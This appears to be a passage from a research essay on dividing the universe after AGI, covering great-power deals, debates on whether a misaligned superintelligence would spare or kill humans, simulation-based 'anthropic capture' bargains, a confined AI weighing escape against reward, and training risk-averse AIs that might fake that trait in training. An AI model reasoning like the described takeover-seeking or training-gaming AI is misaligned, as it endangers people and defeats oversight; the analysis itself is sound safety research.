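Forethought compares this with the rule that children may not marry, take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts. It also cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. After an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, such mistakes could be permanent, because people might no longer be able to earn back their losses through work.

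States could make the same kind of mistake about their own values. Suppose a leading state with a 90% chance of winning accepts an even split because it believes it has logarithmic values. If it later decides on reflection that its values are linear, it has given up an expected 40% of the universe. This could happen because, as Bostrom suspects in *Superintelligence 28*, extra resources may lose their value less quickly in the future, for instance if they can buy more time to live instead of entertainments that nobody has time for. The officials who sign the agreement might also distrust, or fail to understand, the AI systems advising them.

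### The proposed safeguards

Forethought suggests several ways to limit the damage.

- A test could admit only parties that show a real understanding of what they are giving up.
- An impartial body could cancel a deal if it became clear that one party had badly misjudged the terms, given what it could have known when it signed. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, and this power would go further.
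- Society could cap the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%.
- Rules could restrict what owners do with the resources they gain, for example by banning weapons.

Outside examination and a right to cancel are hard to apply to great powers. Nobody has the authority to examine the US and China, and a right to cancel would most help whichever country had pulled ahead.

A cap transfers better, and in the logarithmic model it gives up surprisingly little of the gain. Suppose each power promises to put 10% of what it ends up with into a pool that they share equally. The winner would finish with about 9,500 units and the loser with about 500. At even odds, each power would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 2,179 units, compared with 100 for the gamble without any deal and 5,000 for a full even split. Measured in logarithmic value, the capped deal keeps almost four-fifths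 of the gain from an even split. Even a leader with a 99% chance of winning would slightly prefer it to no deal.

Time limits are another way to let the parties reconsider a deal. Forethought mentions an initial deal covering only the resources that would be useful within about 20 years, with a later negotiation for the rest. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be to them. *How to make the future better* proposes that any major new institution should lapse unless its members reauthorise it. Its example is Intelsat, a US-led project that began under interim agreements and built the first global communications satellite network.

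An expiry date weakens the insurance that made an early deal attractive. If two powers agreed on an even split at even odds, and one had reached p = 0.95 when the deal ran out, that power would demand at least 63% of whatever was still undivided. Forethought recognises this and adds that both powers might race for a stronger position as the date approached.

One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's shorter version of the argument, questions whether deals must be made "early or never". The reader suggests that some agents might be willing to reflect first and then honour the insurance deal they would have agreed to beforehand, with the lucky compensating the unlucky even though nobody signed anything. They might do this because they treat their own choice as evidence of what others in a similar position will choose. The reader would prefer this to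 locking in detailed power-sharing deals, but admits that some agents may not be able to reason this way in time. Forethought tentatively considers deals between great powers the most promising kind, but also the hardest to bring about, partly because they are so hard to enforce.

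## Whether a near-certain winner would leave the loser anything

A leader sure of victory would concede at most what the war would destroy, so if that is almost nothing, the weaker side can expect almost nothing from bargaining. Writers on AI risk have debated the case where humanity is the weaker side and a misaligned superintelligence is the leader. Some think the AI would leave humans nothing, since anything it left them would reduce its own share. Others think it would leave them a little for reasons other than fear of losing.

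Leaving humans something can mean different things. People might survive, perhaps in shelters or as computer copies of their brains. They might keep a living Earth, or hold some share of the stars. The winner would give up very different amounts in each case, so an argument about one may settle little about the others.

### The argument from sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes the popular optimistic argument that a superintelligence would have no need of Earth because the Solar System is so large. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he notes that an AI could surround the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all its light. Earth takes up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the light.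 Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but would refuse to give.

Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault may do good with his money. He claims only that a powerful mind would not, by default, give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it does not share. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI wants humans to live, rather than on its wealth. If it did want them to live, even a much smaller Solar System would be enough. Eight billion people use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The argument also depends on at least one superintelligence continuing to want more energy however much it had.

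### Whether humans could pay

Humans might try to buy their sunlight through trade. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia bakes all the buns for both countries and Sylvania makes most of the hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

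This calculation assumes that the Sylvanians continue to exist. Yudkowsky's counterexample is horses, many of which went to the glue factory after cars arrived because their work no longer paid for their hay. Likewise, humans could pay for $77 of sunlight only by turning it into something that the AI valued at more than $77 and could not get more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

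Humans might still have some bargaining power, because they could cause trouble if the AI tried to kill them. Barnett's view that an AI would prefer a settlement to a war relies partly on this. But an AI with no other reason to spare people would never give them more than it would lose by exterminating them, and human needs are largest, relative to what the AI owns, early in its growth. At Bangladesh's population density, everyone alive today would take up about 4% of Earth's land, not counting farmland, which now covers about a third of it. Once the AI had spread too widely for anyone to switch it off, even a threat to use every nuclear weapon might not be enough to secure that much land. A settlement might therefore be likely and still leave most people worse off than they are now.

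### How much leverage humans would need

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) turns this limit into a bargaining model. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and humans need some share x of it to be as well off as before AI. An AI that doesn't care about humans might still give them that share because it depends on their labour and institutions, or because they could hurt it if bargaining fails. Once the AI doesn't need them at all, only the second reason remains. Mohseni proves that humans can then keep their former standard of living only if x is smaller than γ, the fraction of its potential output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed.

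In the model of war from earlier sections, the leader's expected loss from fighting is (1 − p) + pd, so γ plays the same role as the largest concession the leader would accept. Mohseni's condition compares that concession with what humans need.

Both numbers would shrink as technology improved. Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands and equals 1 before AI. Humans held everything then, so a share of 1/s now gives them the same welfare. If AI made resources a million times more productive for humans, a millionth of the resources would be enough. But γ is measured relative to the AI's output, so it also falls towards zero if that output grows faster than the harm humans can do. Economic growth therefore reduces the share humans need to stay as well off as before, but an AI that neither needs nor fears them still loses something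 on every unit it gives them.

An AI without any such reason would have to care about humans to leave them anything. Mohseni models an AI that values its own output with weight 1 − α and human welfare with weight α. If the AI holds all the bargaining power, α must be at least κ/(κ + s/e) for humans to be as well off as before, where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and e is about 2.718. If κ and s are equal, the required weight is about 0.73. If κ is a thousand times s, it is about 0.9996. Mohseni warns that such numbers depend on the units of the two payoffs, and the required weight approaches 1 only if the AI's use for resources keeps outgrowing that of humans.

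Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But it could harm them without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

Mohseni's standard is demanding, since people could survive on much less than they have today. A winner might leave them enough to survive even if it gave their welfare less weight than the standard requires.

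### The argument from slight care

Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, defends a conclusion like Yudkowsky's in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that an indifferent AI could take both the Sun's energy and the energy in living things. If it enclosed or dismantled the Sun, Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans quickly, since they might build another superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. He accepts that an AI that liked having humans around would not kill them, just as some people keep horses they have no use for. But he thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

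Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares with a guess that killing humans would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought the main danger to people from an indifferent AI was that industry growing at full speed would wreck their habitat, and that keeping Earth livable might slow the AI by something like a month. He argued that with so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the AI's interest in the extra resources.

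Christiano also thought such a preference was plausible. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend far more than that on goals they barely care about. His examples include helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI would have met humans, and a human civilisation would have made it, so there are many ways it could end up caring a little about them. He could see the probability that an AI would care a little falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

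Yudkowsky's Arnault example contains a possible answer. If Arnault gave away his fortune in random lots of $77, he would run out of money before funding three billion purposes. There are far more possible purposes than that, so any particular one would almost certainly get nothing. Christiano's argument therefore depends on an AI being much more likely to care about human survival than about most other purposes. Training on human behaviour may make that so, but it may also give the AI preferences about humans that people would hate.

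Competition between AIs could also remove any care they had for humans. In Mohseni's model, variants that keep more resources spread faster, so those that leave humans a share x lose ground to those that leave nothing, unless the selfish ones face an expected penalty of at least x. That penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of resources that monitors then take away. The shares Christiano has in mind are so small that a little enforcement would be enough. If the caring variants gave up a billionth of their resources, monitors would deter the selfish ones by catching one in a million and taking 1% of its resources, an expected penalty ten times larger than the share given up. Mohseni worries that detection would become less reliable as the AIs became more capable.

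### What it would cost to keep people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made similar estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects keeping physical humans alive to slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. That delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of its long-run resources. He expects preserving Earth's environment to take more resources than putting people in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might take about a trillionth.

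Ord's figure for the expansion of the universe supports the order of magnitude. At three galaxies a year, a month's delay puts a quarter of a galaxy out of reach, or one part in 80 billion of the 20 billion accessible galaxies. Christiano's lower figure, a trillionth of the total, is a fiftieth of a galaxy, which equals the loss from only about two and a half days of delay.

These losses apply to a patient AI with no rivals. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI, which cares much less about what happens later, might value a month at more than a millionth of everything. Several AIs racing each other could be a bigger problem. A few days would barely change the total, but Christiano points out that they could greatly change one AI's share of it. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

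### A share of the budget or a weight on the scales

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small percentage of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys peaches rather than spending 1% of the grocery budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping the humans.

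Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, where the AI will use a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive even after it discovers how much else it could do with them. He thinks people often have such motives, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The reader answered that this makes sense for humans, and for groups of agents who bargain, but is a poor fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

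This disagreement matters because the universe is so large. By Ord's figures, the quarter of a galaxy lost in a month of delay contains between ten billion and a trillion stars. Two AIs could both care slightly about human survival and still act differently: one that valued it as much as one extra star would refuse to wait a month, while one that reserved a billionth of its resources for it could wait more than six years. Mohseni's AI is of the first kind because it gives human survival a fixed weight and compares that with an output that keeps growing. This is why it needs near-perfect alignment, while Christiano's AI needs hardly any.

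Another commenter pressed the point with a rough estimate of the maximum computation matter could perform. If a comfortable life takes a hundred times a person's body weight in matter, one second of that life would use up 10³⁹ operations, roughly three billion years of work for all the computers now in existence. That is an enormous number of operations but a negligible fraction of what the accessible universe could perform, so it is decisive only for an AI with the first kind of care.

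An AI might also care about something other than the people alive now. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he would still count replacing people with an optimised imitation as killing them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about promises. Even if training gave an AI some taste for keeping deals, it argues, flourishing people would almost surely not be the best way to satisfy whatever that taste became.

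Greenblatt counters that respect for what existing beings want is a fairly natural motive. He asked whether humans who met aliens attached to their own planet would do something as bad to them as killing them, and several readers thought humans might. Nobody in the exchange has evidence from a system anywhere near as capable as the one they are discussing, and the two sides interpret the single example of human behaviour differently.

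### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still save them if somebody else paid it to. Soares agrees that it might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he doesn't rule out that humans would end up in an alien zoo. Saving humans this way would require the AI to expect to meet buyers, and the buyers to want what humans want. One of Greenblatt's readers compared the idea to Pascal's wager with many gods. Some buyers might pay for a thriving human society, but others might prefer a perfectly preserved copy that never runs.

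Buyers might not have to meet the AI. In acausal trade, parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants, because each can predict how the other reasons. Christiano thinks arguments of this kind are quite strong when the AI would have to give up so little. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (posting as So8res) rejects the suggestion that an AI would leave humanity a few stars for such reasons.

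The most detailed proposal in reply is David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom's 2014 book also mentions it briefly under the name "anthropic capture".

1. In some possible worlds, humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. It then simulates many civilisations that are about to build AGI, well enough that a young AI can't tell the simulation from reality.
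2. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does. It passes if it leaves people free on Earth and modifies itself so that it will never harm them. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
3. The simulators give an AI that passes ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

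A misaligned AI in the real world would not know whether its world was real or a simulation. Matolcsi counts Earth as one planet, so by sparing it the AI gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is a simulation. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would do better on average by sparing Earth if the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven, about 9%.

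One planet looks like too small a reward, however. A patient AI that spares people loses most from the delay, and a month's delay loses it billions of stars. Ten planets would not make up for that. At even odds of being in a simulation, the reward would have to exceed a quarter of a galaxy, unless the AI could spare people without slowing down. A civilisation that held billions of galaxies could give that much, but the total it would have to give depends on how often humanity succeeds. For an AI with linear values, the rewards across all the worlds where humans succeed must at least match the losses from sparing people across all the worlds where humans fail. This would take about one part in 80 billion of the successful civilisations' resources if success is as common as failure, and over 1% if there is one success for every billion failures.

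In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares argues that if humanity is 75 lucky coin flips away from success, the worlds that succeed are so rare that their inhabitants could barely secure one star for the others, even if they gave up everything. The arithmetic holds, since 2⁷⁵ is about 4 × 10²², which falls within Ord's range for the number of accessible stars. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad. He also thinks it is fair to count every world that diverged from ours in the last 200 years, which would include many where humanity had better prospects.

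Soares also objects that simulators might have no reason to reward kindness to humans in particular, and that a successful civilisation might prefer to keep its planets for itself. Matolcsi replies that people who want to rescue others could use their own resources, and he promises to do so himself if he gets the chance. He admits that the plan is a poor choice for anyone who only wants to maximise total happiness, because it gives up several planets in one world to save a single planet in another.

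### Comparing the sizes

The writers in this dispute give fractions of different things, so the table uses Ord's figures to put them on one scale. The conversions are arithmetic and do not come from the writers.

| What the AI gives up | Size | Fraction of what | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight for Earth (Yudkowsky) | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | the Sun's output | less than a billionth of one star |
| One star for humans to keep | 10⁻²³ to 10⁻²¹ | accessible universe | one star |
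| Enough to keep uploads (Greenblatt) | about 10⁻¹² | accessible universe | 0.02 galaxies, or 2.4 days' delay |
| A month's delay | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | accessible universe | 0.25 galaxies |
| A three-year delay | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | accessible universe | 9 galaxies |
| Largest concession if 1 − p = d = 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | accessible universe | 400 galaxies, or 133 years' delay |

Greenblatt estimates that expanding mostly in space and leaving Earth intact would delay the AI by at most three years. A three-year delay would lose it nine galaxies. Giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output for ten years would set it back by only roughly a seventh of a second, although the same figure happens to be given for the three-year delay. So the sunlight is not the main loss from sparing Earth, even for an AI that wants everything.

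Suppose that humans have one chance in a hundred million of defeating the AI, and that a war would destroy a hundred-millionth of everything. Under the concession formula, an AI with linear values would give up 400 galaxies rather than fight, which is 1,600 times what it would lose from a month's delay. It would spare humans purely out of self-interest, as long as sparing them removed the danger.

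The assumed numbers may be too generous to humans, though. To destroy a hundred-millionth of the accessible universe, a war on Earth would have to delay the AI's expansion by about 67 years. A takeover that delayed the AI by one week would put only about three parts in a trillion out of reach. If humans also had only one chance in a trillion of winning, the AI would concede about four parts in a trillion to avoid fighting, which equals nine or ten days of delay. The AI would then lose more by waiting a month than by fighting. Waiting a month is better for the AI only if the chance of defeat and the fraction destroyed add up to more than about one part in 80 billion.

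Sparing people might also leave the AI in some danger, as Soares's worry about a second superintelligence implies. Let r be the chance that the spared humans would later cause the AI to lose everything. Sparing them is then worthwhile only if r plus what the AI gives up to do so is less than (1 − p) + pd. If r is one in a billion, an AI that expects to lose 2 × 10⁻⁸ by fighting should still spare them, but an AI that expects to lose 10⁻¹⁰ should not.

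Christiano thinks r could be very small. He expects that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humans far below one in a billion. Another commenter says that several superintelligent police for every human would use few resources compared with what the humans themselves consume. If so, an AI that is already secure has only a weak reason to kill everyone to prevent a rival AI, because it could supervise them instead. The reason is stronger during the takeover, when the AI can't yet supervise anyone.

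Even a large number from the formula is only the most the AI would accept. If it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it might keep all 400 galaxies and let humans live under supervision.

### Surviving, keeping Earth and holding a share of the stars

Greenblatt's estimates of the danger mainly concern survival. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people would die, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to save them. He therefore estimates a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning one worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources.

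Industrial expansion accounts for 15 points of Greenblatt's 25% estimate of the chance of extinction. The rest comes from AIs that kill people in order to win or hold power, and from AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. A tiny motive to spare people would do little to prevent either, since killing might be the safest way to secure victory. Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that AIs would care enough about human survival for its own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on it at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would supply the incentive at about 75%, but only if the AIs care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

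Greenblatt's figures also depend on what counts as dying. He does not count it as death if a person agrees to become an upload, or would accept it on reflection, but he does count changes that the person would consider as bad as death. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, but only two for killing their bodies and running copies of their minds.

Soares is mostly arguing about the loss of the accessible universe. In his reply to Christiano, he says he is not confident that humanity would be denied a small future on a spare asteroid, or perhaps around a star, but he considers this question minor by comparison. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. On that view, warning people of near-certain death would mislead them if the speaker actually expected humanity to get a small, permanent refuge.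 Soares disputes this account of what people care about, and he thinks most exotic ways to survive would still look like death to the people concerned.

An AI that let humans survive might also give them a modest share of the stars, since it would be giving up little more. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star, a few decades after the takeover, would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources, so an AI that had already accepted a month's delay would barely notice it. A large share would mean giving up much more. Greenblatt defines a takeover as the AIs seizing effectively all power, and Matolcsi, who asks the AI for only one planet, agrees with Soares that no civilisation could get half of one universe by giving up less than half of another.

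## How each side values more resources

One rival might be content with a few galaxies while the other wants as many as it can get. Lopsided odds can then make the gains from dividing the universe instead of fighting for it much larger or much smaller, depending on whether the likely winner or the likely loser is easily satisfied.

### The four pairings

If a leader has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of everything, and both sides value resources linearly, then by the earlier formulas the war is worth 98.01% of the universe to the leader and 0.99% to the weaker side.

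Now suppose a satiable side is fully content with 0.1% of the universe, about 20 million galaxies, and its satisfaction rises in proportion to its share up to that point. Either side would have far more than this after winning, so a satiable side cares only about its chance of victory. A satiable leader with a 99% chance of winning values fighting as much as a guaranteed 0.099% of the universe. A satiable weaker side, with a 1% chance, values it as much as a guaranteed 0.001%.

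The table gives the surplus for each pairing as a percentage of the accessible universe. The figures are calculated from the model rather than taken from a source.

| Leader's values | Weaker side's values | Surplus at p = 0.99 | Surplus at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | linear | 1% | 1% |
| linear | satiable | 2% | 50% |
| satiable | linear | 99% | 50% |
| satiable | satiable | 99.9% | 99.9% |

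When one side values resources linearly and the other is satiable, almost all of the surplus from dividing the universe is the share that the linear side could not expect to win by fighting. That share is about half the universe at even odds, 2% if the linear side is likely to win, and 99% if it is likely to lose.

At odds of 99 to 1, the result depends almost entirely on the leader's values. Changing the weaker side's values from linear to satiable adds only about one percentage point, whoever the leader is.

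However, the surplus measures the amount of resources, not how much good they do. Two satiable rivals need only 0.2% of the universe between them, so most of their 99.9% is of no use to either.

### A small price for one side and everything for the other

With a linear leader and a satiable weaker side, the leader could give the weaker side the full 0.1% it needs and keep 99.9%. That is 1.89 percentage points more than the leader could expect from war, an improvement of less than 2%. The weaker side would be certain to get everything it wants, instead of having a 1% chance. The 2% surplus is much smaller than the 50% available at even odds, but the leader would concede up to 1.99%, about 20 times what the weaker side needs.

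More extreme odds eliminate that margin. With p = 0.9999 and d = 0.0001, the leader would concede at most 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% the weaker side wants. The weaker side should still accept, because a guaranteed fifth of what it wants is far better than a 1 in 10,000 chance of all of it. If a fifth were useless to it, the two sides could draw lots for the full 0.1%.

Many satiable goals would need much less than 20 million galaxies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes one group that wants a good society by ordinary moral standards and another that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took every other galaxy, each would get nearly everything it values. The first group's share would be one part in 20 billion, so a linear leader would agree unless both its risk of defeat and the expected damage from war were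 almost zero.

### Why a satiable leader might still refuse

A deal with a satiable leader creates an enormous surplus, but the leader gains very little from it. Its chance of getting what it wants rises from 99% to 100% at best. It should therefore accept a deal only if it is more than 99% sure that a rival holding nearly the whole universe would leave its share alone. Offering it more galaxies would not help, since it has no use for them. A satiable weaker side should accept any promise that it thinks has more than a 1% chance of being kept.

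Anna Salamon of MIRI described this limit in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. In her example, a confined AI can either try to escape and take over the universe, with an 80% chance of success, or cooperate for a modest reward. If its values are satiable and it is more than 80% sure of getting the reward, it cooperates. Once the AI is powerful enough that it is more likely to escape than to receive the reward, no trade is possible. Salamon adds that small promises are easier to trust than large ones, particularly if people can keep them quickly.

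### Values that are only mostly satiable

Few people or states probably have purely satiable values. A government might care mainly about its citizens' safety and comfort, but also slightly about having more galaxies. Forethought suggests that people like this could get most of what they want from a bargain made now. Once they were very rich, they would value additional goods linearly and be much harder to satisfy.

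Suppose the leader gets 90% of its maximum possible value from its first 0.1% of the universe, and the other 10% rises linearly with its share. At p = 0.99 and d = 0.01, fighting is worth 98.9% of the maximum, so the leader would need a guaranteed 89% of the universe to do equally well. If the linear part were only 2% of the total, it would need 49%, and at 1% it would need only about 0.1%.

The leader's demand jumps because the linear part of its values only has to outweigh a 1% chance of defeat. If the leader values the extra galaxies more than avoiding that small risk, it holds out for a large share. So a leader can be 90% satiable and still bargain much like a linear one, and the closer it is to certain victory, the smaller the linear part needed for this.

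### Agents with increasing returns

Tomasik's unusual agent, who values a happy brain by the square of its size, has values that curve the other way. It values a share x at x², so a gamble on winning 1 − d with probability p is worth p(1 − d)². The guaranteed share that it finds equally good is √p × (1 − d). Two such rivals can agree on a division only if

(√p + √(1 − p)) × (1 − d) < 1.

At even odds, the square roots of the two sides' chances of winning add up to about 1.41, so war would have to destroy at least 29% of the universe before any division was better for both sides. At p = 0.99 the square roots add up to about 1.09, and the threshold falls to about 9%. At p = 0.999 it is 3%. These thresholds follow from applying Tomasik's quadratic values to the model, but he does not calculate them.

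Lopsided odds help rivals of this kind reach a deal, because when one side is almost sure to win, there is less of a gamble to enjoy. If only one side is quadratic, it matters which. A quadratic weaker side with a 1% chance of winning would want 9.9% of the universe, ten times what a linear one would accept, and a linear leader would agree only if war would destroy about 8%. If the leader is quadratic and the weaker side linear, they can agree if war would destroy half a percent.

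Whenever d is above zero, both sides would still prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war to the war itself. Agents with increasing returns to resources are therefore a problem for dividing the universe, but they can still avoid war if the loser accepts the lottery's result.

### What people want from very large wealth

People today seem to value additional wealth less the more they have. Salamon cites Posner, who asked people whether they would prefer a guaranteed happy life in the United States or a 10% chance of superhuman existence for a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Most apparently chose the happy life. Salamon would take the gamble, but she expects that almost anyone would choose the happy life if the chance were small enough, such as one in 10²⁰.

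Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, sees the same attitude in politics. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2026 that rebellions are much rarer in rich liberal democracies than they were among peasants and slaves, largely because well-off people have a lot to lose and little to gain.

These examples are about what people want for themselves, which may differ from what they would want from galaxies. Forethought argues that once people have met their self-interested needs, they will spend additional wealth on whichever preferences have the slowest diminishing returns. If so, most of the universe would go toward satisfying linear preferences, or even ones with increasing returns, although most people hardly act on such preferences now.

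These preferences might be altruistic, since someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would always want another galaxy. They could also be selfish: Forethought imagines people who want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, shrines to their own image, galaxies as collector's items, or more galactic art than a rival has. A rival who wants more than the other side is especially hard to satisfy, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

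Forethought offers some weak evidence about the altruistic version. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn them about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Great wealth therefore does not seem to turn people into altruists. These figures also don't show that billionaires' other wants are satiable, since they keep the remaining 94%, even if only to own it. Forethought very roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as among people in general.

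Rivals with linear values would have little to gain from trade unless the same resources could serve both their aims. For example, a society that was both blissful and wise might satisfy one group that valued bliss and another that valued wisdom. Forethought doubts that such combinations would often exist, because the most efficient way to satisfy each linear view is probably very specific. Similar values can reduce the gains from trade further. Two groups that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

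Evidence about states is thinner. A state's decisions depend on leaders, voters and rules, and there is no obvious reason to expect those decisions to match any one person's preferences. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology and AI, offers an argument instead of evidence.

### Growth as a reason not to be greedy

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* assumes that each side values resources logarithmically, and considers rivals who expect total resources to grow enormously. When the total is fixed, one side can gain only at the other's expense. But if the total is about to grow a thousandfold, both sides gain vastly from getting half of it, and far less from raising their share from 50% to 90%.

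An example with numbers that are not Drexler's shows the size of the effect. Two rivals each hold half of today's resources. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, half of a total a thousand times larger is worth 3 more than what each has now, and 90% of it is worth 3.26 more. If one side tries to seize 90% and fails, it keeps only its present holdings. Trying for 90% instead of accepting half is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 8%. If resources were going to grow by only half, the attempt would be worthwhile with a chance of failure up to about 59%.

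Growth therefore discourages greed between evenly matched rivals, but it does much less at lopsided odds. A leader with only a 1% chance of failure would still try to seize 90%. To be deterred, it would have to expect growth by a factor of about 10²⁵, which is more than the number of stars in the accessible universe. The leader would be more deterred if failure also meant losing what it already had.

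Drexler accepts that a logarithm describes people badly over such a range. It implies that doubling an income of $100,000 is worth the same as having $200 million instead of $100 million, though most people would much prefer the first. He infers that people judge outcomes relative to their current position, and that they would care even less about the difference between two enormous fortunes than the logarithm implies. That would make a leader closer to satiable and a deal easier to reach.

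He also recognises that an argument about resources has limits. Some people want power over others, and growth does not make that power less scarce. Wars also have causes besides resources, such as religion, grievance and fear of attack, and he thinks these causes could still have effects after any shortage ends.

### Training AI systems to want less

The values of an AI system depend partly on how people train it, so developers may be able to influence them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes doing this deliberately. A misaligned AI with linear values and a 50% chance of taking over would rebel unless people offered it more than half the universe. The proposal is to train AIs towards the utility function

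u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Utility rises towards 1 and never passes it, so the AI is close to satiable.

In Forethought's example, α = 0.01, and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and people have only a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay. Cooperating is better for the AI if 0.51 × u(payment) is more than 0.50, so the payment has to give it about 98% of its maximum utility, which takes about $394. If α were ten thousand times smaller, the payment would be $3.94 million, still negligible next to half the universe.

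By the same formula, if the AI were 99% sure of winning and 99.5% sure of being paid, about $530 would be enough. If it were only 98% sure of being paid, no sum would be enough. So as the AI's chance of winning rises, the payment it needs hardly grows, but it must be more confident of being paid. Forethought accepts that its method would fail with AIs that were nearly certain of success. It hopes instead to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their own misalignment or help to align their successors.

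An AI with a much higher α could also be dangerous, because it might steal $10 with near certainty instead of cooperating for a larger but less certain payment.

Forethought admits that an AI that already wanted vast resources and knew it was in training might also pretend to be risk-averse until it had a real chance to take over. Forethought thinks risk aversion is simple enough to instil before an AI can reason this way, but says it is only cautiously hopeful.

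### How current language models gamble

Developers can safely train a model only on small gambles, but the choice that matters involves the whole universe. Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), tested how well such training carries over to larger stakes. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B chose a safe option labelled as cooperation in 2.45% of questions with astronomically large prizes. After training on low-stakes questions with the two best methods, it did so in 65% to 67% of cases. It still failed to choose the safe option about a third of the time, and a single failure could be disastrous.

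Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the desired character in writing and trained models to act as if they could always see that description. Google's Gemma models came close to the behaviour of a model that could actually see it, while Qwen models changed much less. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on close calls, and all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

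These experiments show how training can change a model's attitude to risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the attitudes models have without such training by offering them a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a smaller or larger one. In tests with small token prizes, successive OpenAI models moved from risk aversion to almost exact risk neutrality. The researchers suspect that newer models simply calculate the average payoffs and choose the option with the larger one.

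When the gamble was for dollars, it paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed nearly risk-neutral at every size. Four frontier models became more cautious as the sums grew, and at $10 million they would give up between about 8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 24% (Claude Sonnet 5) of the average payoff to avoid the risk.

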